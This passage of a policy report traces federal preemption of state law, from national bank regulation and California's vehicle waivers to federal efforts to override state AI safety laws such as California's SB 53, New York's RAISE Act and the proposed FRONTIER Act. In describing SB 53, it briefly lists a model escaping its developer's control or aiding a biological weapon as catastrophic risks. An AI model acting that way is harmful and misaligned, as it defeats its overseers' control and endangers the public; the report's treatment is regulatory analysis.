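The OCC lost two years later, in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). New York's attorney general had asked several national banks for private lending data to check whether they had broken state fair-lending laws, and the OCC and a bank trade group sued to stop the request. Federal law denies states "visitorial powers" over national banks, and the OCC's rule stretched that phrase to cover almost any state enforcement action. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that states could not inspect a national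 bank's books on demand but could sue it for breaking state law.

By then the mortgage market had collapsed. Some observers blamed the OCC for gutting the states' power to stop predatory lending. Others replied that national banks and their subsidiaries had made only a small share of subprime loans, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress sided largely with the critics. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 kept preemption for national banks but limited the OCC's power to declare it wholesale. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *State law preemption standards for national banks and subsidiaries clarified*:

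- A state consumer finance law gives way only if it discriminates against national banks, if it "prevents or significantly interferes with" their powers, or if some other federal law displaces it.
- The OCC must decide case by case, looking at one state's law and any others with equivalent terms, and must have substantial evidence for its finding.
- The OCC must reconsider each finding at least every five years, after inviting public comment.
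- State law applies to national banks' subsidiaries again, which reversed *Watters*.
- State attorneys general can sue national banks to enforce applicable law, as *Cuomo* had held.

### Interest on escrow accounts

Many mortgage lenders collect money for property tax and insurance and hold it in an escrow account until the bills come due. New York requires them to pay at least 2 percent interest, so a homeowner with an average balance of $4,000 would earn $80 or more a year. Bank of America paid no interest and told borrowers that federal law preempted the rule. The Second Circuit agreed, reasoning that federal law preempts any state attempt to control a power that federal law grants to banks, however small the effect.

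In *Cantero v. Bank of America* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that test because it would displace nearly every state law regulating national banks. Dodd-Frank had adopted the standard of a 1996 case, *Barnett Bank*, and the Court told judges to compare each state law with those in its earlier decisions. Small differences between laws can decide the outcome. Kentucky could make banks hand over abandoned deposits, but California could not take dormant deposits without proof that the owners had abandoned them, because taking them might discourage customers from using the bank. The justices left the lower court to decide which kind of law New York's resembled.

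NCLC (2024), a consumer law group, welcomed *Cantero* but complained that the OCC's rules were still too broad fourteen years after Dodd-Frank. The First and Ninth Circuits then ruled against preemption in similar escrow cases, but on May 5, 2026, the Second Circuit again held that New York's law was preempted.

Ten days later the OCC finalized its own finding, the *Preemption Determination* (2026), that federal law displaces New York's law and similar laws in 13 other states and territories. It also issued a rule letting each bank decide whether to pay interest, and had explained that state interest laws would "directly conflict" with that rule. The determination and the rule both took effect on June 18, according to Orrick's *OCC finalizes escrow account rule and preemption determination* (2026).

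The OCC relied on *Fidelity Federal v. de la Cuesta* (1982), in which a federal regulation let savings and loan associations choose whether to demand full repayment when a borrower sold the house. The Supreme Court held that the regulation displaced a California law limiting that choice. Supporters of the OCC's finding also argued that borrowers pay for the interest in other ways. One submitted a case study of Iowa, which had repealed its own interest rule. The study found that lenders had passed most of the cost on through higher loan fees. But the OCC did not rely on such data, because it regards preemption as a legal question.

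Opponents called the finding field preemption, which Dodd-Frank rules out. The OCC can fairly reply that it addressed one type of law and declined requests to cover others. Its companion rule is harder to defend. If the agency can declare that federal law leaves any banking decision to the bank, and then find that state law conflicts with that freedom, few state banking laws are safe from preemption. That is close to the result the Supreme Court rejected in *Cantero*.

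*OCC preemption moves could be headed for Supreme Court* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that critics think the OCC is reviving an approach Congress curtailed. Ten states sued in August to block the OCC's new policy, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Sues to Block Trump Administration’s Lawless Handout to Big Banks* (2026). The OCC has asked the court in Portland to dismiss the case or move it elsewhere, according to Law360's *States Rip OCC's 'Beltway-Centric' Bid To Move Escrow Suit*. In October the Supreme Court asked the Trump administration whether the Court should hear the escrow disputes, according to Law360's *Justices Seek Trump Admin's Views In Escrow-Interest Fight*.

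### California's exception for cars

The 1967 law that barred states from setting emission standards for new cars let California apply for a waiver because California already had its own standards. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must grant the waiver unless it finds one of a few faults listed in the law, such as that California does not need the standards to meet "compelling and extraordinary conditions." Since 1977, other states have been able to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and California can still try stricter ones.

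The EPA granted nearly every waiver request until 2007, when it refused to let California limit greenhouse gases. Nash studied this refusal as a case of null preemption. The EPA reversed its decision in 2009. It withdrew part of a later waiver in 2019 and restored that part in 2022.

In 2025 opponents got around this process by using the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule with a simple majority in the Senate. The EPA sent Congress three waivers, including the one for California's plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office and the Senate parliamentarian had both concluded that waivers were not rules. Congress canceled the three waivers anyway, after Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers lobbied for relief, and President Trump signed the resolutions in June. California and ten other states sued,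 and the case was still pending in September 2026, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules to Congress* (Shepardson, 2026).

In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them from 2009, covering cars, trucks and lawn equipment. If Congress cancels them, a future president could not restore California's power as easily as after an ordinary change of policy, because an agency cannot issue a rule that is substantially the same as a canceled one without a new law.

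On September 2, Judge Beryl Howell, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., temporarily blocked the plan. The EPA had argued in California that the 1996 act allowed the review and kept courts out of it, according to Law360's *EPA Says Calif. Can't Stop Congress From Reviewing Waivers*. Howell found that California would probably win. Mindock (2026), in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress*, explains that Congress can generally cancel rules but not orders, which decide a particular application, and that the EPA had relabeled the waivers as rules. Howell called this "gamesmanship" and told the agency to undo what it had done since June, as far as it could. The injunction protects a decades-old exemption (Beamer 2026, *Court Stalls EPA Plan to Override California's Vehicle Pollution Standards*).

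California's exception lasted more than fifty years, longer than most of the designs in the table. It is vulnerable because the state needs federal permission for each new set of standards, and opponents can attack that permission without changing the Clean Air Act.

### State attorneys general as enforcers

Congress can also write one national standard and let states help enforce it. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998, for example, requires websites to get parents' consent before collecting young children's data. A state attorney general can sue violators in federal court after notifying the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can join the case. In 2019 Google and YouTube paid $170 million to settle claims by the FTC and New York, and New York received $34 million of it.

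Letting states enforce a federal law can make preemption easier for them to accept, but it gives them no say over the standard. In September 2003, California passed a strict law against unsolicited commercial email. Senders would have needed the recipient's consent, and recipients could have sued for $1,000 per message. That December, President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which allows such email until the recipient opts out. The act displaced most state laws on commercial email, except those against falsehood and deception, and took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's law was due to start. State attorneys general can enforce the federal rules, but those rules permit much of what California had tried to ban.

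The CAN-SPAM design has held up so far. Federal appeals courts read its preemption clause broadly in 2006 and 2009, and Congress has left the arrangement in place.

State enforcement matters most when the federal agency stops pursuing cases. Dodd-Frank let state attorneys general enforce federal consumer finance law, but against national banks they can enforce only the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's regulations, not the statute's general ban on unfair practices. In February 2025 the bureau dropped a lawsuit accusing Capital One of misleading savers about interest rates, and New York's attorney general sued the bank over the same accounts less than three months later.

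### How much an agency's own claim to preempt counts

A valid regulation, like the one in the 1982 savings and loan case, has the same preemptive force as a statute. An agency's opinion that federal law displaces state law carries much less weight, as the Food and Drug Administration's did in *Wyeth v. Levine*.

Some scholars doubt that agencies should have the power to preempt state law. Rubenstein (2012) cites the argument that "federal laws" in the Supremacy Clause means only statutes passed by Congress, along with a competing reading that allows agencies to preempt. The first reading has had little practical effect because courts have accepted preemption by regulation for decades.

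For forty years agencies also benefited from *Chevron* deference, the doctrine behind the *Brand X* ruling on broadband. *Preemption of State Law for National Banks and Their Subsidiaries* (Murphy, 2004) described how it helped bank regulators. In *Smiley v. Citibank* (1996), the Supreme Court accepted the OCC's view that credit card late fees were interest. National banks can charge customers in any state the interest their home state allows, so a bank based in South Dakota could charge Californians late fees that California law might have forbidden. In 2013 the Court held that *Chevron* applied even to an agency's interpretation of the limits of its own power.

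The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still weigh an agency's view on its merits, as the Court did with the FDA's in *Wyeth*.

For the hypothetical 72-hour law on AI incidents, suppose Congress gave a federal office power over "the safety of AI services," and the office concluded that this included deciding what developers must report to states. Before 2024, a court that found the phrase ambiguous would probably have had to accept the office's reading if it was reasonable. Now the court would ask whether that reading was the best one.

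Congress can still deliberately give an agency discretion. If Congress told the office to set "reasonable" reporting deadlines, a judge would mainly check that the office had stayed within its limits and explained its choice. Suppose the office gave developers 15 days so that their engineers could contain the damage before writing reports. A court could find that the 72-hour law obstructed that choice, much as lawsuits over airbags obstructed the federal plan to phase them in.

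The Court also left in place earlier rulings that had relied on *Chevron* to uphold particular agency actions. *Smiley* therefore remains good law, and Dodd-Frank separately preserved national banks' power to charge their home state's rates.

*Loper Bright* has a limited effect on the OCC's preemption findings because, since 2010, Dodd-Frank has required courts to judge them by their thoroughness, reasoning and consistency. But Dodd-Frank also preserved whatever deference courts gave the OCC's other interpretations of the National Bank Act, and *Loper Bright* removed most of that. The OCC's escrow rule may now be harder to defend. The statute lets the agency place "restrictions and requirements" on banks' real estate loans, and judges must decide for themselves whether that includes the power to exempt banks from state limits.

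Under *Loper Bright*, courts also do not defer to an agency that reads a statute as leaving room for state law, so states cannot rely on a friendly administration's interpretation.

### Floors, ceilings and the cost of mistakes

The 2004 rules made federal lending standards a ceiling, the most that national banks had to meet. Buzbee argues that ceilings are riskier than floors because they give one institution the final decision at one moment. Legislatures and agencies are slow to revisit old choices, often lack information that companies have, and can come under the influence of the industries they regulate. A ceiling also shuts out the evidence that lawsuits bring to light.

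In an interview in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Scholar/Authors Discuss Their Books on Preemption, Part Two*, Buzbee described the typical federal regulator as underfunded, with outdated rules that it enforces unevenly. Buzbee accepted that preemption is sometimes justified, mainly when states demand physically incompatible products or when different rules would destroy economies of scale.

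Supporters of ceilings reply that companies need a single final decision in order to plan. Buzbee (2009) concedes that under a floor, companies often face several lawmakers and overlapping duties. *A Defense of the Doctrine of Preemption* (2024) argues that making national banks follow fifty states' laws would cost far more than it gained. Differing state laws do impose costs, but their size depends on the rule. A bank can fairly easily apply a different escrow rate in each state because it knows where each house is, while a carmaker would struggle to build fifty kinds of engine.

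Evidence from the drug industry supports both sides. The federal ceiling on drug tracking delayed protections that California had already scheduled, as Buzbee's argument would predict. But lawsuits claiming, on weak evidence, that the morning sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects drove it off the market, and a federal floor does not stop states or juries from being too strict. Buzbee's case is therefore strongest where federal rules are likely to be too weak or to go out of date, and weaker where an agency has recently examined the product.

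Congress can also reduce the risk of a ceiling by requiring regular review. Under Dodd-Frank's five-year rule, the OCC must invite comments on its escrow finding by 2031 and then decide whether to keep it. However, the OCC reviews its own decision, which weakens this safeguard.

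## How is Washington trying to override state AI safety laws?

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws, but Congress has not, so it has yet to choose between a floor and a ceiling for AI safety. Since 2025 Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration have tried several ways to override state AI laws, and a bipartisan group in the House has proposed a national standard. By late November 2026 no federal statute or court ruling had overridden a state AI safety law.

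### What the state laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier models," general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, summarize their risk assessments when they release a new model, and regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

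The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be a type listed in the act, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The act defines these incidents fairly narrowly. For example, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, counts only if it leads to death or injury. The act also protects employees who report dangers and carries penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50.

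SB 53 has its own preemption clause, which bars California's cities and counties from adding rules on the subject. It also lets the state's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's if it is at least as strict. California's drug-tracking law, by contrast, was written to stop applying once any federal law covered the subject, however weak.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline as the hypothetical law. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. It was the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*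 adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

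Lawyers disagree about whether these laws form a patchwork. Levi and colleagues think they do. But DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the Illinois audits, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that they amount to a de facto national standard. The view that they don't form a patchwork fits the texts better. A developer that writes one good safety plan can probably use it in all three states, although it will have to track different reporting deadlines.

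### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025, before any of these laws existed, the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of a budget bill. Hung (2026) quotes the text, under which no state could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems. With some exceptions, it would have covered laws on subjects as different as deepfakes and hiring software.

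A plain ban was unlikely to survive the Senate's Byrd rule, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, proposed giving states a share of $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI laws. The money would go through the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42 billion fund for building internet networks. Critics warned that the wording could also put a state's existing BEAD money at risk.

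Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's law against AI imitations of musicians. She and Cruz agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws, but she soon abandoned the deal and helped lead the effort to remove the ban. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. State lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans had opposed it, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

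The vote exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear that he had lost.

Republicans tried again that November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). House Majority Leader Steve Scalise considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress reliably passes, and President Trump publicly backed it. Negotiators left preemption out of the final bill in December.

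### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot repeal a state law, so this one gave several agencies the job of putting pressure on states:

- The Justice Department was to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state AI laws and deny the states that have them BEAD's non-deployment funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its networks.
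- The FCC was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The FTC was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices displaces state laws that make AI models change truthful answers.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the order, a White House framework and a proposed FTC statement as the main federal attempts to override state AI laws in the following year. It doesn't mention an FCC standard, which would probably fail for the same reason the broadband order did in *Mozilla*: the FCC lacks the statutory power.

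In the framework, published on March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress set a "minimally burdensome national standard" and stop states from regulating AI development. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems."

On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on its proposed statement, which relies on the federal ban on deceiving consumers. The FTC argues that if a state makes a developer adjust a hiring model to recommend equal shares of men and women, and the adjusted results are less accurate, the state is making the developer mislead its customers. On this theory, a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme."

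EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the preemption theory is right, it hardly affects the three state safety laws, because reporting a stolen model to a state does not make the model's answers less accurate.

### The constitutional arguments

The order told the task force to look for state laws that existing federal regulations preempt. That ground is weak against AI safety laws because almost no federal regulations cover AI safety. The order's second ground is that a state law "unconstitutionally" regulates interstate commerce. This ground relies on the dormant Commerce Clause, a rule courts infer from Congress's power over trade between states. The rule limits state burdens on that trade even when Congress has passed no law, so it is separate from preemption.

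The Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13 percent of the country's pork but produce almost none of it, so the law mainly affected farms in other states. The pork producers argued that California was in effect regulating farming in Iowa. All nine justices refused to adopt a nearly automatic ban on state laws that have the effect of regulating business in other states.

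The producers also argued that the law's burden on interstate trade outweighed its local benefits. Courts can strike down a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike if that burden is "clearly excessive" compared with the benefits. Five justices rejected this claim, for different reasons. Some thought judges could not weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. The other four justices would have let the producers try to prove their case. At least six justices still accepted that courts can weigh a law's burden on trade against its benefits.

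After *Ross*, a developer cannot defeat New York's 72-hour reporting rule just by showing that it changes how a company in San Francisco behaves. The rule applies equally to New York companies, and filing a report is a small burden for a large developer. Laws that force changes to the model itself are more vulnerable, since a company may have to sell the changed model everywhere. Audit requirements are also more vulnerable if many states demand separate audits with different methods.

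Free-speech claims may be a greater danger to disclosure laws. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, because the requirement forced the companies to speak on contested political questions. A state could answer that a report on a model's safety tests is closer to an ordinary product disclosure. But a developer that disagrees with the state about what counts as a catastrophic risk could make a similar free-speech claim.

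### Colorado rewrites its law

Unlike the three safety laws, Colorado's 2024 AI Act required companies to take reasonable care that AI systems used for decisions such as hiring and lending did not discriminate. Trump had criticized it by name in his order. The legislature had already postponed the law once, to June 30, 2026, when Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop it in spring 2026. The Justice Department also went to court against the law.

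On May 14, before any court had ruled on those suits, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements," according to Broadband Breakfast.

The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado without proving its legal theories. But the lawsuits were probably not the only cause. Polis had signed the 2024 act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, and local businesses had lobbied against it for two years. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law in 2026 although the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked him to veto it.

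### The June 2026 draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have barred state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it offered federal rules in exchange. The draft would have required large developers to write safety plans and report serious incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing office that would have received $100 million a year.

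The 269-page draft also covered subjects from cybersecurity to workforce training. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft's preemption clause could displace the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

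### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below. The money thresholds cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Who is included | Main federal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
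| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan, with a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

The federal bill is stricter than California's law, SB 53, in several ways. It would count the theft of a model's weights as an incident even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, while the federal bill would also have an outside body judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough.

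The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day. State attorneys general could choose to receive incident reports and sue developers for penalties, but only under the federal standard.

In return, Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The ban has no expiry date, whereas the one in the June draft would have ended after three years. The July *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets.

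The ban on state incident reporting clearly covers the hypothetical 72-hour law. But Section 9(c) protects general laws that do not single out AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, laws protecting minors, and states' rules for their own purchases. An injured person could still sue a developer under ordinary negligence law. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they cover disclosures by employees, while Section 9 is about disclosures by developers.

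### Problems in the wording

The word "new" in Section 9(b) is ambiguous. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it was in force before Congress acted. The sponsors clearly meant to displace it, and a ban on enforcing state laws makes little sense if it covers only future ones. But courts put the text ahead of a sponsor's summary. Congress could prevent the dispute by deleting "new".

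Section 9 also covers more companies than the rest of the bill. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who builds or owns an AI model, whatever its size. If a company trained a model with a tenth of the computing power in the federal threshold, and the model turned out to be good at designing pathogens, the company would have no federal duty to publish its test results, and no state could require it to.

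This gap could widen because the Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it, even if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power. California's legislature found in SB 53 that smaller developers' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation, which Section 9 would prevent the state from passing.

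The timing leaves another gap. Section 9 sets no start date, so it would apply as soon as the bill became law, but large developers would have at least a year to publish their safety plans and arrange their first audits. In the meantime, California would be unable to enforce its own safety-plan requirement. Congress created a similar gap when it replaced state drug-tracking rules in 2013.

A separate provision would override part of state injury law. If an AI model causes a catastrophe, victims could not sue the licensed organization that had assessed it, except in federal court for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. They would have to prove their case with "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than most civil cases require. The protection might encourage organizations to take on risky assessments, but it also removes a reason to do them carefully.

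### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill replaces the ban with "floor preemption," so stricter state laws would survive. Trahan promised in the announcement to release the full text later, according to Targeted News Service.

A floor would remove most of the problems with Section 9(b), but it would need a way to compare state laws with the federal one. Suppose a state requires reports within 24 hours but counts only incidents in which someone is hurt, while the federal law allows more time and counts every theft of a model. The state law is stricter about timing and weaker about coverage. Congress would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or individual provisions, and whether a court or the Commerce Department makes the comparison.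 If individual provisions were compared, a developer might have to follow the state's 24-hour deadline for injuries and the federal rule for thefts.

A carefully written federal floor could strengthen state laws, because Congress can authorize states to burden interstate trade in ways the dormant Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, as it did for insurance in 1945. Courts require Congress to make that intention unmistakably clear, so a clause that merely leaves stricter state laws in place might not be enough.

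### What the parties want

The CCIA wants a single national standard. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on the CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It is also a poor guide to the cost of AI safety laws because it covers state AI laws in general. Wagener counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, and very few dealt with catastrophic risks.

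AI developers have taken different positions on preemption. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Anthropic opposed the ten-year moratorium and endorsed SB 53, though it said it would prefer a federal standard. A company that already publishes safety plans gives up little by supporting a law that requires its competitors to do the same.

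California's governor, Gavin Newsom, defended SB 53 partly by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That defense would be much weaker if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, even if the act set a ceiling on state rules. In a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte says the bill would protect the public and give developers "clear rules of the road."

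EPIC's objections go further than Newsom's. Its director, Alan Butler, argues that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws." He is right about the executive order, but Congress can preempt state laws, and *Murphy v. NCAA* limits only how Congress words the statute.

Senator Marsha Blackburn has taken a middle position since helping to defeat the moratorium. In December 2025 she announced a bill to write Trump's order into law. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from her office, contrasts the bill's federal protections with "AI amnesty." The bill would make AI developers responsible for preventing foreseeable harm to users, a broader duty than any in SB 53.

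### The new Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that Democratic control could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends, and it will expire then if it doesn't. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees in July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill approved by a committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

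Trahan sits on the Energy and Commerce Committee, the main committee for the bill, and will be in the majority when she can reintroduce it. That makes her floor a more likely starting point than the July text. But the bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, who wants a light national standard, could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

Democratic committee chairs can also question officials about the litigation task force and try to restrict its budget. They cannot easily stop the Justice Department from suing states, so the administration can keep pressuring states through the courts and broadband funding. If Congress remains deadlocked, the state laws stay in force. New York's and most of Illinois's take effect on January 1, two days before the new Congress begins.

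## What do the earlier cases predict for each attempt?

The three state AI safety laws have only somewhat better than even odds of still applying in full when the next president takes office in January 2029. Their opponents have seven main ways to block or weaken them, and the earlier industries tried something close to each. The biggest threat is an act of Congress that sets federal duties and forbids states from requiring more.

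In the table, a route succeeds if it stops California, New York or Illinois from enforcing a duty to publish safety plans, report incidents or hire auditors. The percentages are rough judgments based on the earlier cases and the politics of the next Congress. One of the last two rows covers companies' voluntary promises to the White House, and the other covers states that give in to a lawsuit before any court has ruled.

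| Route | Closest precedent | Chance of success by January 2029 | What would prove the forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits with no federal AI statute behind them | Broadband companies' suit over California's net neutrality law | 10% | A federal appeals court blocks one of the duties |
| Agency declarations | The FDA's 2006 preamble on drug labels | 3% | An appeals court rules that an FTC or FCC declaration displaces one of the duties |
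| Conditions on federal money | Broadband funds and net neutrality, 2026 | 5% | One of the three states suspends its law to get the money |
| Bare moratorium | Internet tax ban, 1998 | 2% | Congress bans state AI laws without putting duties on developers |
| Federal ceiling | Drug tracking, 2013 | 20% | Congress passes one |
| Federal floor | Consumer finance law, 2010 | 15% chance of passing, but stricter state duties would survive | A court lets the floor displace a stricter state duty |
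| Reclassifying AI under an existing regime | Kalshi's sports contracts | 3% | An appeals court accepts that an older statute displaces one of the duties |
| Voluntary commitments | Holocaust insurance agreements, 2003 | 1% | A court treats the commitments as federal law |
| State retreat without a ruling | Colorado, 2026 | 10% | One of the three states weakens or suspends its law because of a suit |

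### Lawsuits that rely on existing law

The broadband companies that sued California had no federal net neutrality rule to rely on, and the Ninth Circuit refused to block the state's law. An AI developer that sued over SB 53 would be in a weaker position, because the broadband companies could at least cite the FCC's decision to repeal its rules, whereas no federal agency has ever regulated AI safety plans.

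The developer would do better to rely on the First Amendment. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California rule that made online businesses write reports on whether their products might expose children to harmful material. The businesses had to give the reports to the state only on request, but the court still treated the requirement as compelled speech. SB 53 also requires companies to give opinions about risk in their safety plans. A state could much more easily defend a requirement to report the theft of a model, because such a report is mostly factual. Most of the 10 percent is therefore the chance of a partial ruling against safety plans or risk summaries.

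A lawsuit can also lead a state to change its law before a court rules, as when Colorado replaced its AI Act while xAI and the Justice Department were challenging it. But Colorado's law covered many ordinary businesses, and the governor had wanted changes from the start. The safety laws cover a few large developers, so legislators hear fewer complaints from local employers. California's response to the net neutrality suits may be a better guide. The state agreed to a pause in enforcement that lasted more than two years, but it never weakened its law.

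The threat of a suit did not stop Illinois, which passed its safety law seven months after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws. The threat may have discouraged other states, but this is hard to measure because nobody can count the bills legislators decided not to introduce.

### Agency declarations and voluntary promises

The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy resembles the FDA's 2006 preamble. Both agencies had power over the subject, and both announced a conclusion about state law without adopting a binding rule. The FTC followed a better procedure because it asked for public comment first. But even if its theory is right, the statement would barely affect the safety laws. The FTC could strengthen its position with a formal rule, although its rules on deceptive practices usually take years to adopt.

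On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

A voluntary arrangement once helped defeat a state disclosure law. California required insurers to publish details of policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could make claims. Meanwhile, presidents had signed agreements with Germany and other countries that encouraged insurers to settle these claims through a voluntary commission. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that California's law was preempted.

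The resemblance to the accord is superficial, because *Garamendi* rested on agreements with foreign governments and the president's power over foreign affairs. A company's promise to the White House is not a federal law or a treaty, so it does not override state law under the Supremacy Clause. A developer would have a better argument if the president signed an agreement with another country on reporting AI incidents, but in 2008 the Court took a narrow view of the president's power to override state law.

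The accord could still affect California's law if the state chose to let it. SB 53 lets the state accept federal standards in place of its own reporting rules, and those standards can include guidance as well as binding law.

### Conditions on federal money

California has already refused to give up its net neutrality law for broadband money, and the AI condition in Trump's 2025 order puts only the leftover part of that fund at risk.

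An agency also needs Congress's permission to attach a condition to a grant. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit stopped the first Trump administration from withholding grants from cities over their immigration policies. In 2020 the Second Circuit, which covers New York, allowed similar conditions on a policing grant because it read the law behind the grant as authorizing them.

Congress can do much more. In 1984 it threatened to withhold a small share of federal highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Supreme Court upheld the threat, and every state had complied by 1988. A similar condition on federal AI money would probably have more effect on states without a safety law, because they could take the money without giving anything up.

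### A bare moratorium

The 1998 ban on internet access taxes was also null preemption with a time limit. Congress kept renewing it and then made it permanent, so a temporary ban on state AI laws might last much longer than planned.

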